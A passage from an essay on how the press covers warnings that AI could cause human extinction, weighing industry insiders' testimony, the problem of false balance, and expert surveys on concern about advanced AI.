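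Philip Ball makes a broader charge in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine Prospect. He thinks the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and that journalists let it by assuming that the people who build a technology must know best. He describes Hinton telling the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable", to which the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed" in the news about AI.

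The charge is historically weak. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and NPR's profile of Soares's organization dates from 2011, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. People outside the companies told this story first, and some of them now want the companies stopped. Ball is more convincing about whom journalists believe. Coxon's claims were old, as Ball says, and they became news because of where Coxon had worked. The counts support Ball in one case out of three. Axios leans heavily on people from the industry, but the Times relies mainly on scientists, and Kaste doesn't quote the big AI companies' staff.

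### Insiders and equal time

Company staff know things that outsiders don't. Coxon told NPR that his fear came from seeing firsthand how fast the systems were improving, and Nolan thought it significant that colleagues still on the payroll endorsed his warning. But staff also have an interest in how the danger is described, and it is hard to say whether that leads them to understate or overstate it. A company has a reason to play down the transcripts that worried Relman and Esvelt, because it wants customers to think its product is safe. It may also want investors to think its product is immensely powerful. In 2024 Scott Rosenberg, managing editor for technology at Axios, observed that prophets of doom and prophets of utopia share a "self-serving" belief, because it puts their own work at the center of the universe.

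If a stake in AI can lead insiders either to exaggerate its risks or to play them down, a reporter can't correct for it by discounting what they say. People who resign lose some of the motive, but they may still want their old field to matter. Axios counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns by June 2025, but that figure would be more informative alongside the number who shared the concerns and stayed, or never had them. Interviewing another journalist, as PBS News' *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) did with Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal, doesn't help much either, because a good reporter can explain a dispute without having a stake in it but can't settle what happened inside a laboratory.

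Separating what insiders have seen from what they predict helps more. Coxon is a strong witness on how quickly models improved during his three years in the industry, but neither he nor anyone else has observations to report on whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. Huo's story is the most useful of those compared here because part of it covers events that had happened and that outsiders had investigated.

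The other difficulty is false balance, which means giving two sides equal time when expert opinion isn't equally divided. Quoting one worried researcher and one unworried researcher suggests an even split. Dorsey's *Are AI Experts Worried About Its Threat to Humanity?* cites a 2022 survey of people who had recently published at two major AI conferences, in which 82 percent were concerned about the risks of highly advanced AI. By that measure, a one-on-one debate understates how common concern is. But the typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey of the same year put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at only 5 percent. Three of Kaste's six sources think doom is at least as likely as not, or in Soares's case close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI, so that selection overstates how confident the worried majority is.

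Both results can be right, because a person can worry a good deal about something they consider unlikely. Which one a reporter should use depends on whether the story is about experts' worries or about whether they expect the worst. Both results date from the year ChatGPT came out, so they are a poor guide to what researchers thought in September 2026.

Equal time is also a problem in coverage of weapons, because the experts don't divide neatly into two sides. Palacios is skeptical about amateurs but not about professionals, so a producer who booked him as the skeptic would get only half of his opinion.
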